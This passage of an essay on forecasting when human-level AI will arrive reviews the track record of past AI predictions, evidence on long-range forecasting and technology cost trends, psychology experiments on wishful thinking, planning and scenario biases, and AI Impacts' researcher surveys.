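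The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw, which AI Impacts describes as a selection bias. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2012, six of the twelve predictions have failed: three of the 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The 10-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. If people's prediction habits never change, failed predictions should therefore look shorter than the whole set. If the two look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala found, later predictors must have given fewer long timelines than earlier ones. The resemblance therefore suggests that habits changed, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred from it.

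Comparing earlier and later predictions directly gives better evidence, and it mostly restores their conclusion. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AI at similar distances. For any given distance, the share of people who expected AI by then differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. However, most of the predictions come from a span of about twenty years, so the comparison is weak evidence about the longer run. The six predictions from before 1980 do stand out, because all of them predicted AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. The chance of that would be less than 2% if they came from the same distribution as the rest.

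For its own analysis, AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. It removed surveys, duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few that the original search had missed. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, and the dates remained widely scattered. This scatter is the strongest evidence against the accuracy of individual forecasters, because dates that differ by decades can't all be nearly right. It is weaker evidence against the group as a whole. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that the combined distribution can be informative even if most of the forecasters are badly wrong.

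### Predicting AI just before one's own death

Another popular suspicion is that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) traced this idea to a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. Maes collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared them with the year each predictor would turn seventy. The years matched, but she didn't keep the data.

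Kelly collected his own set of predictions of the singularity, a moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. About half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming, generously, that everyone lives to 100. From this he formulated the "Maes-Garreau law" (Joel Garreau is a journalist who had noticed the same hope), which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them.

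Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which predicted dates should cluster around the predictor's expected death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) were within five years of the expected death.

Kelly's looser version also fits the data poorly. In the discussion under *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?* (Armstrong, 2012), Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and found that 31 predictions fell before the predictor's death and 34 after it. When he kept only each person's first prediction, 19 fell before and 27 after. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, the young would predict it much further away than the old. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation between age and predicted time to AI as −0.017, which is practically zero.

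Maes may still have been right about her colleagues because, as AI Impacts observes, copying a mind would save its owner fairly directly, whereas human-level AI wouldn't obviously save anyone. The result rules out only one form of wishful thinking. People could also expect AI too early because they would enjoy having it or have staked a career on it, and neither motive would produce a link with age.

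### How often the field was over-optimistic

Muehlhauser (2016) found one real period of over-optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts treated it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the embarrassment. Muehlhauser did the study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, to examine the common argument against short timelines that AI researchers have promised human-level machines many times and always failed. He read histories of the field and looked up the original predictions.

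A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. These made money for a while. The collection has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on extrapolating trends in computing power. Researchers at the time were openly nervous about the hype. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior scientists warned their colleagues against raising expectations too far.

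Muehlhauser also thinks that people exaggerate the early optimism. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep the jobs in which their relative advantage was greatest, such as operating earth-moving equipment. This second prediction doesn't soften the first as much as it seems to, since a machine can be capable of a job that people still do more cheaply. The first prediction was about what machines could do, and on that reading Simon was wrong.

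The other famous example, a 1970 prediction attributed to Marvin Minsky, may have been made up. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers complained of made-up quotations. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald" and claimed abilities for a Stanford robot that it came nowhere near having.

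A better guide to opinion at the time is a 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, published by Donald Michie. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of them expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Nearly three in five were therefore too early by most definitions, since the periods they chose had ended by 2022, but the largest group chose the longest option. AI Impacts treats the survey as substantial evidence that the field was not generally over-optimistic, because it had about ten times as many respondents as there are individual predictions from before 1980. But it also notes that the survey was flawed, because respondents apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years.

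Optimists also publish more, since someone who thinks AI is 200 years away has little reason to write an article about it. Most early AI papers gave no dates. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest roughly agreed with them. The difference was roughly a decade. For example, the median for AI researchers outside AGI was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in a set of interviews. AI Impacts suspects a larger bias, of around two decades, because optimists are more likely to become AI experts.

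### Dartmouth and Kurzweil

Counting predictions doesn't show how good each one looked when it was made. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) tried to judge several by what was known at the time.

One early prediction appeared in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting. Its organisers thought that ten men working for two months could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They were as close to experts as anyone could be. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester had designed an early IBM computer that went into mass production. The organisers knew from experience what computers could do, and their plan split the problem into sensible parts.

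Armstrong and colleagues judge that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its day, but it was very wrong. Computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people could manage, so it was natural to assume that things everybody can do, such as understanding a sentence, would be easier still. Nobody yet knew that these were often harder for computers.

Nine years after the meeting, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, wrote a scathing report predicting that the field's early successes would lead to disappointment. He was largely right, and for good reasons, such as the difficulty computers would have with ambiguous language. But he was wrong to suggest that digital computers were near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a sensible reader in 1965 would have trusted the experts over him. Muehlhauser guesses that he would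 have found Dreyfus convincing, but admits he can't know, because he read the report with fifty years of hindsight.

Kurzweil offers a rare chance to score one person on many predictions. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he described the world of 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split the description into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers, each with the list in a different random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments in all:

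| Verdict | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

One volunteer supplied almost a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the shares by only about a percentage point. Armstrong and colleagues were impressed that 42% of the statements were rated true or weakly true, because many were quite specific. Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 and, on another count, 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his method of extending trends in computing deserved more trust than his personal judgement, since someone who scores himself so generously isn't learning much from his mistakes.

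Whether 42% is good also depends on how sure Kurzweil was, and the assessment had no probabilities to work with.

### Limits of the record

If each date in the collection of AI predictions is a median, as Armstrong's method assumes, about half of them should pass before human-level AI arrives, even if the forecasters are good. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 all failed because human-level AI had not arrived, so they amount to far fewer than 15 separate tests of the forecasters' judgement.

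The predictors didn't mean the same thing by human-level AI, either. AI Impacts cites two AI researchers who answered the same interviewer. Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean an AI that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, even if it can't do the same things. Nils Nilsson reworded the question to ask when AI could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. A table of dates lists the two answers as if they were about the same event.

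Muehlhauser could assign 46 of the 65 predictions in the edited collection to just three groups: five early AI scientists, 18 futurists who knew each other from the 1990s, and 23 people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He suspects that people from another network, such as machine learning researchers, would have found a rather different set of predictions.

People began to use the record of predictions as evidence before many of the predicted dates had arrived. The median date was 2030, so about half of the predictions were for that year or later. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, is for 2029. The predictions that looked like a stock twenty-year guess in 2012 will look fairly accurate if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, but nearly all of the predictions will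 have been too early if it takes until 2080.

### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Long-range forecasts from other fields, where the outcomes are known, might show how far ahead people can predict. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for a record of such forecasts and was disappointed. He examined forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned a new study of old ones.

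Many earlier long-range predictions were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast expected automation to advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might include a chess computer or a program that does well only on intelligence tests. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow to 6.35 billion by 2000 was much easier to check. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. To find out whether 400 cities had passed a million inhabitants by 2000, commissioned researchers had to guess from figures for other years.

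Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and there was usually no baseline to compare their forecasts with, such as a simple extrapolation or the guesses of educated laypeople. Without a baseline, a person who predicts only easy things will seem to be an excellent forecaster. Muehlhauser also found that even the most prominent forecasting exercises seemed to have no plan for checking the results, which gave the forecasters little incentive to be accurate. Anecdotes about brilliant or ridiculous old forecasts are no substitute for a fair test, because people choose them to suit their argument.

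He thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research came closest to a proper test. Tetlock's best-known forecasting tournaments, which produced the superforecasters, mostly covered one to six months. His earlier project on expert political judgement included a few much longer-range questions, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits those questions.

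In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They required that change over 25 years be uncommon (under 25% of cases) but not vanishingly rare (at least 5%). Forecasters could not have named the American president 25 years ahead, but they could easily see that Pakistan was more likely to test a bomb than Ireland.

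Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to borders. Both groups were less accurate the further ahead they forecast. Accuracy fell faster for border changes, where specialists had no advantage at short range, which is some reason to consider a forecaster's short-range record when judging her long-range forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence. Few people had expected forecasters to show any skill at 25 years, so the long-range questions were an afterthought. The samples were small, the probability scale was flawed, and the forecasters had little time to think. The results would also have changed if history had gone slightly differently. If Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been larger, while a nuclear war would have eliminated that advantage.

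The study at least contradicts the strongest sceptics, who hold that any forecast over decades is worthless. Its implications for AGI are less clear, because nuclear specialists could compare many countries, some of which had already built weapons, and look for known warning signs such as enrichment plants, whereas AGI forecasters have no past cases and no agreed warning signs.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe an error that applies directly to timelines. People are bad at adding up risk over time. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

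1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war becomes a 63% chance over a century. Many people underestimate such totals because they judge how likely an event seems and then barely adjust for the length of time. Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance each year is committed to a 53% chance within 25 years, whether or not that number feels right to her. Asking forecasters for both figures is an easy way to check whether their views are consistent.

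### Errors in forecasts of technology costs

Forecasts of technology costs have the most encouraging record. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used historical data on 53 technologies to measure how wrong a simple trend forecast usually is. They used hindcasting, which means they made a forecast from a past year using only the data available up to then and compared it with what happened. They repeated this for other years and technologies.

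Their model is a random walk with drift. In its simplest form, let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

Because y is a logarithm, this means the cost changes by a steady percentage on average, more in some years and less in others. The shocks are permanent because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, and a bad year doesn't make a good one more likely.

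Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m years and extends it τ years ahead. She can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks will push the cost off course, and the variance of their total grows in proportion to τ. Her estimate of the drift is also slightly off because of past shocks, and this error repeats every year, so its variance grows with the square of τ. If the yearly shocks are independent and have standard deviation K, the total variance of the forecast error is

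K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term dominates at short range, so the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon. Once the horizon is much longer than the period of data, the second term dominates and the error grows in proportion to the horizon. The table shows the typical error for shocks of about 10% a year (K = 0.1), as a factor by which the forecast cost is too high or too low.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 20 years of data |
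|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 |

Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated, which makes the errors larger if good years tend to come in runs. When they rescaled the hindcasting errors accordingly, different technologies and horizons followed approximately the same distribution, so a forecaster can know in advance roughly how large her error is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond used this to put probabilities on the future cost of solar panels. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes another estimate, in which the errors grow faster. In that estimate, the square root of the logarithmic error rises linearly with the horizon, so doubling the horizon would quadruple the error.

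If two methods of extrapolating the same history agree, that only weakly confirms either forecast. Moore's law in its general form relates falling costs to time, while Wright's law relates them to the total amount produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two and finds that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

Dividing the error in a trend's level by the trend's yearly slope gives the error in the date. In the table, a ten-year forecast from 20 years of data is typically off by a factor of 1.47. If the cost falls by about 10% a year, it will typically reach a given level about four years earlier or later than predicted. If a quantity doubles every year with the same yearly noise, the typical error in the date is about half a year. Faster trends therefore give more precise dates, provided that they continue and the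 forecaster knows which level to wait for.

AI capability trends may meet neither condition. The known error distribution comes from technologies that were produced long enough to have long cost records, and it may not apply to other trends. Capability series are also short, and the table shows how much less accurate long-range forecasts are when the series is short. The drift is constant in the model, but it could fall for AI, because progress has relied on fast-growing spending that can't outgrow the economy forever. It could also rise if AI begins to do much of the research.

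Solar progress is also easier to measure than AI progress. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar per watt means nearly the same thing in 1990 and 2010, whereas AI benchmarks soon saturate. Solar forecasters also know their target, such as the price at which panels undercut coal. The capability level required for AGI is a guess, and an error in that guess can matter far more than noise in the trend. If a capability doubles every year, a tenfold error in the required level moves the forecast date by more than three years, and a thousandfold error moves it by about ten.

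## Experiments on wishful thinking and imagined scenarios

When measurements don't settle a question, such as what level of capability AGI requires, forecasters have to use their judgement, which may be biased towards the future they want or the one they can picture most clearly. Old predictions are poor evidence about these biases because nobody controlled what the predictors wanted or imagined, as psychologists can in experiments.

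### Wanting an outcome

Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, cite this as an early example of a link between preference and expectation that researchers have since found among voters, soccer fans and professional investment managers. The link doesn't prove that hope caused the expectation. Someone who has heard good things about a candidate may both like him and think he will win, and some voters come to prefer whoever seems to be winning.

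Krizan and Windschitl use the term desirability bias only when wanting an outcome makes a person think it more likely. To show this, an experimenter has to control what the participants want. Krizan and Windschitl found only 17 research reports that met this standard, and most were about games of chance.

A researcher named Marks tried a typical game on children in 1951. Each child knew what share of the cards in a pack had pictures and predicted whether she would draw one. Drawing a picture won a point with one pack and lost a point with another pack that had the same mix. When 10% of the cards had pictures, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, but none expected to if it would lose one. Undergraduates who later played the same game were much less wishful. Across all the packs, 61% of them expected a picture when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

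Krizan and Windschitl averaged the results by the kind of answer that participants gave:

| Answer | Setting | Participants | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no prediction | Games of chance | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| Probability or confidence rating | Games of chance | 286 | Practically none (0.01 standard deviations) |
| Probability | Contests and other realistic events | 409 | Small (0.20 standard deviations) |

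The effect in the top row is large enough to raise the share of people who predict an outcome from 40% to 60%, but it almost disappears when people state a probability instead. If half the cards are pictures, both guesses are equally likely to be right, so a player can guess the outcome she wants without misjudging the odds. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) found support for this explanation, called biased guessing, in five further experiments.

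This is some reason, though not a strong one, to ask AI forecasters for probabilities rather than a single year, because they can't work out the probability of AGI by 2035 the way a card player can work out a probability from the pack. The realistic experiments are therefore more relevant, but there are few of them and they disagree. In two of them, students joined arbitrary teams for a darts contest, and each team rated its own players' chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team did. In another, participants could earn more if a teammate won a trivia contest. They were too optimistic about the teammate in categories that looked easy and too pessimistic in ones that looked hard, and these effects cancelled out overall.

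Another experiment suggests that hope might affect a forecast by changing how people interpret evidence. Participants would get $15 if a particular contestant won a contest in estimating numbers of dots. The prize made no difference to their probabilities until they learned the result of a first round, which they then seem to have interpreted in favour of the outcome they wanted. If the bias works this way, it could easily affect forecasts of AI, because forecasters have many ambiguous results to interpret.

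Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know the outcome will show whether they were right. Someone forecasting AGI for 2045 has little of that incentive. Even frequent feedback may not prevent wishful thinking. Massey and two co-authors (2011) expected that experience might teach people to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones without making them less optimistic, because extra information also helps people justify what they want to believe. They followed sports fans through a season, rewarding accuracy and giving extensive feedback. The fans were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks.

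### Predicting when work will be finished

People often believe their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it by phoning 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses. On average, the students expected to submit in 33.9 days but took 55.5. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted 48.6 days. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real delays were longer.

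About 30% of the students finished by the date they thought most accurate, and 49% finished by their worst-case date. Their worst-case dates were therefore roughly what a well-calibrated forecaster would have given as the median. But students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77), so a group of forecasts can be much too early and still put events in nearly the right order.

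In another experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about their past experience. Buehler and colleagues then tried to correct this in an experiment with 123 students, who had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. Some students only made a prediction. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same and also described how the new assignment might follow that pattern.

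| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, early or late (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past made little difference to students' predictions unless they had to apply it to the current task. Applying it removed the optimistic bias, but individual predictions were no more accurate, because enough students now predicted dates that were too late to balance those who predicted dates that were too early. Correcting for optimism can therefore make a group's average forecast right without showing which individual forecasts are wrong.

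Buehler and colleagues also gave other students information about one of the people doing the computer assignment and asked when that person would finish. These observers thought more about obstacles and past performance, and their predictions erred in the other direction, averaging 1.7 days too late. *Backward planning*, a later paper, reports that researchers have documented the planning fallacy for a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks. But the fallacy concerns people's predictions of their own work.

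### Imagining an outcome

A vivid idea of the future may affect a forecast even if the forecaster has no stake in it. Before the 1976 election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who had imagined Carter's victory rated him more likely to win than those who had imagined Ford's did. According to Kitzmann and Mistele's *The Availability Heuristic*, the students knew that the scene was hypothetical, so they hadn't mistaken it for news.

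Earlier researchers thought such effects came from explaining an event, because an explanation supplies causes. Carroll found that students who also had to explain the result gave the same answers as those who only imagined it. He concluded that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic.

In his second experiment, he asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win–loss record. The effect may be weaker when people have to predict a specific number, though two experiments with students can't establish that.

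Imagining a scenario can make a forecast earlier or later, depending on what happens in the scenario. Someone who has just read a detailed account of AGI arriving in 2028 may raise her probability for 2028, but an equally detailed account of a war that cuts off the supply of chips could lead her to predict a later date.

### Stories with several steps

A detailed story can also lead people to commit the conjunction fallacy, the logical error of judging two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for it at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

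One group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. A second pair of questions gave a smaller difference. Forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of both that fall and a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%.

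Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a plausible cause that the others hadn't considered. That would have been a good reason to give a higher number, and the others' mistake would have been overlooking that cause. But suspension alone includes every case of invasion and suspension, so the two averages can't both be right. The experiment shows that experienced forecasters' probabilities can depend on how much of a story they hear, but not which group was closer to the truth. All the estimates were also below 1%, where people find it hard to tell probabilities apart.

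The same error is easy to make with a story about AI. Suppose a scenario has three steps: AI automates programming by 2028, this greatly speeds up AI research, and the faster research produces AGI by 2032. A reader might think each step 70% likely and come away feeling that the whole story is about 70% likely too. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three happen is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

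or about 34%. With ten such steps it would be under 3%.

The steps of a good scenario usually aren't independent, since each one makes the next more likely. If the first step has a 70% chance, and the two later steps each have a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 57%. The right number for each step is therefore its probability given that all the earlier steps have happened.

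The 34% is also only the chance of reaching AGI by 2032 by this route. If there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2032 when the scenario fails, the overall chance is 34% plus a fifth of the remaining 66%, or about 47%. A sceptic can make almost anything look impossible by listing ten necessary steps and multiplying their probabilities, but the result is reliable only if every step really is necessary.

Tversky and Kahneman describe a related reason people often overestimate a plan's chance of success. Success is easy to imagine because it is a single chain of steps that each seem likely. Failure can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely, and people tend to underestimate their combined probability. For AI timelines, this could mean giving too little weight to delays that nobody has thought of, or equally to routes to AGI that nobody has thought of.

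### What reduces these errors

Some fixes only require rewording the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the combination. The error rate fell to 31% when another group first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when the question asked about numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. Someone forecasting AI could likewise estimate each part of a scenario before the whole, and ask in how many of 100 possible futures the whole scenario would come true.

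The largest experiments on forecasting real events come from the Good Judgment Project, the university team behind the superforecasters. It took part in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports two years of results on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to take either no training or one of two courses lasting about 45 minutes.

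The probability course taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The scenario course taught them to consider more possible futures, draw decision trees and avoid incoherent stories. The table gives the first-year Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period each question was open. On the version of the score that Mellers and colleagues used, 0 is perfect, and always forecasting 50% on yes-or-no questions gives 0.5.

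| Training | Working alone | In teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Scenarios | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Probability | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Over the whole first year, both courses improved accuracy, and probability training helped more. Teams did better than people working alone, including those who could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. In the second year, teams of the best forecasters from the first year scored 0.19 over the same middle weeks, against 0.28 for ordinary teams with probability training. That gap partly reflects the top forecasters' existing skill, since Mellers and colleagues had chosen them for it. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which Philip Tetlock co-wrote about the same tournament, found that differences in skill were surprisingly consistent over time and correlated with intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

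The project provides weaker evidence about feedback, because all the forecasters could see their own scores and there was no group without feedback to compare them with. The experiment also didn't measure wishful thinking or the conjunction fallacy separately. Training could have improved the scores by reducing either error, or by making people better informed about base rates. The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none for much more than a year. The habits that helped are sensible for AI forecasters too, but these scores don't show how much those habits would improve a forecast for 2045.

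### Motives of AI forecasters

None of these experiments asked people to predict when AGI will arrive. The closest evidence is that old AI predictions show no link between forecasters' ages and the dates they predicted, which counts against one motive, the wish to live long enough to see AI. Researchers could easily test the effect of imagined scenarios directly by asking one random group of AI forecasters for the chance of AGI by 2035, and another for the chance that AI automates programming and AGI then arrives by 2035. If the second group gave the higher number, the forecasters would have the same weakness as the analysts in Istanbul. Testing the effect of their hopes would be harder, because no experimenter can assign someone a stake in AGI comparable to a career or a fortune.

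Forecasters may have motives for giving early dates. A company that needs investors benefits if those investors think AGI is close. A bold prediction gets a researcher more attention than a cautious one, and people who hope that AI will cure diseases may want to believe it will come soon. Someone who fears AI may stress early dates to persuade others to act. Forecasters may also have motives for giving late dates. A distant AGI is comforting to anyone whose job or plans it would upset, and a scientist who has spent years arguing that current methods can't work would have to admit a mistake if those methods soon produced AGI. Fear could also favour late dates, since the desirability bias would make a frightening outcome seem less likely.

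The planning fallacy also leaves it unclear whether AGI forecasts are too early or too late. A company predicting its own next system is much like the thesis students, and might predict too early. But most people who forecast AGI are observing other people's work, and Buehler's observers predicted too late. Todd's finding that nearly everyone underestimated recent AI progress also makes it risky to assume that forecasts are too early. The comparison with companies is imperfect too, because a company head has some control over the outcome. If she wants AGI by 2030, she can spend more money on it, so her wish is slight evidence about the date.

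An employee with shares in an AI company may predict early AGI because of the shares, but, like the AGI researchers among the old predictors, she may also have chosen the job because she already thought AGI was close. Even a proven motive wouldn't show that a forecast is wrong, though it does affect how much a listener should learn from it. Suppose you give AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and a company head announces that it will happen. If she would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% when it was false, your estimate should rise only to 50%. If an independent expert would say so 60% of the time when it was true and 10% when it was false, his announcement should raise it to 80%. If the company head would say it regardless of the truth, her announcement should leave you at 40%, not lower. If she publishes data or an argument, other people can check it without trusting her.

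### What scenarios are good for

Scenarios are a risky way to arrive at a probability, but they have other uses. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* warns readers to notice how many details a futurist adds to a prediction, since each one makes it less likely to come true in full. This objection is fair when someone offers a story's detail as evidence for it, but weaker when someone writes the story to find out what her forecast depends on.

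Tversky and Kahneman, who documented the error, accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. A forecast that only gives AGI a 50% chance by 2032 leaves a critic little to examine. A forecaster who also describes how it might happen has to state the order of the steps, how long each one takes and who pays for it. A reader who doubts the ending of *AI 2027* can look for the step she rejects, such as the automation of coding in 2027. Two people who disagree about AGI may find that they disagree mainly about that step.

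Forecasters can get these benefits with less distortion if they write down an overall probability before they read or write any scenario. They can then work through several scenarios, including at least one in which AGI comes late, and estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it. If the combined probability of a scenario's steps is higher than the original probability of its ending, the forecaster has to change one of the two numbers. It might be the original one, because the scenario may include a route to AGI that the forecaster had overlooked.

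## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Asking many people for a forecast averages out the errors that differ from person to person. It doesn't remove errors that most of them share or errors caused by the wording of the question. Wording errors can be checked for in the AI Impacts survey, where randomly chosen groups received differently worded versions of nearly the same question. These groups should give about the same date. If their dates are decades apart, at least one is wrong, and this can be known before AGI arrives.

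### How AI Impacts collects its forecasts

For its surveys, AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. Up to 2022 it used two machine learning conferences, and since 2023 it has used five conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method explains that in 2023 the team wrote to every author whose address it could find, about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people worried about AI risk had no special reason to take part. The team also paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders.

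The survey has had four rounds. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest. Portfolio reported that the group ran this round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

| Round | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
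| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10%, down from 15% in 2023. Almost a quarter of the responses came from people invited by mistake, and removing them left 1,580. These response rates are low but not unusual. AI Impacts cites a review of 199 surveys which suggests that about 10% is normal for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations.

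A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. The 2023 survey team checked for this by looking up details of many non-respondents. People whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Sarma and colleagues worry about the opposite bias, that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Keeping the invitation vague can't prevent this if optimists were more likely to become AI researchers in the first place.

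### From three answers to one date

Each respondent answers a question about timing with three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will be until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain how they turn these answers into a single forecast. Three points don't make a complete curve, so they fit one to each respondent's answers. They use the gamma distribution, which starts at zero and can have a long tail of late dates. Two numbers determine its shape, and the team picks the pair that makes this sum as small as possible:

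(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's three probabilities, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the matching numbers of years, and F(t) is the fitted curve's probability of HLMI within t years.

The team then averages the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%, which isn't the same as the date the median respondent would give. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2080 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 95% and 97%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 40%, which is far from any of the five answers.

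### The same question in different words

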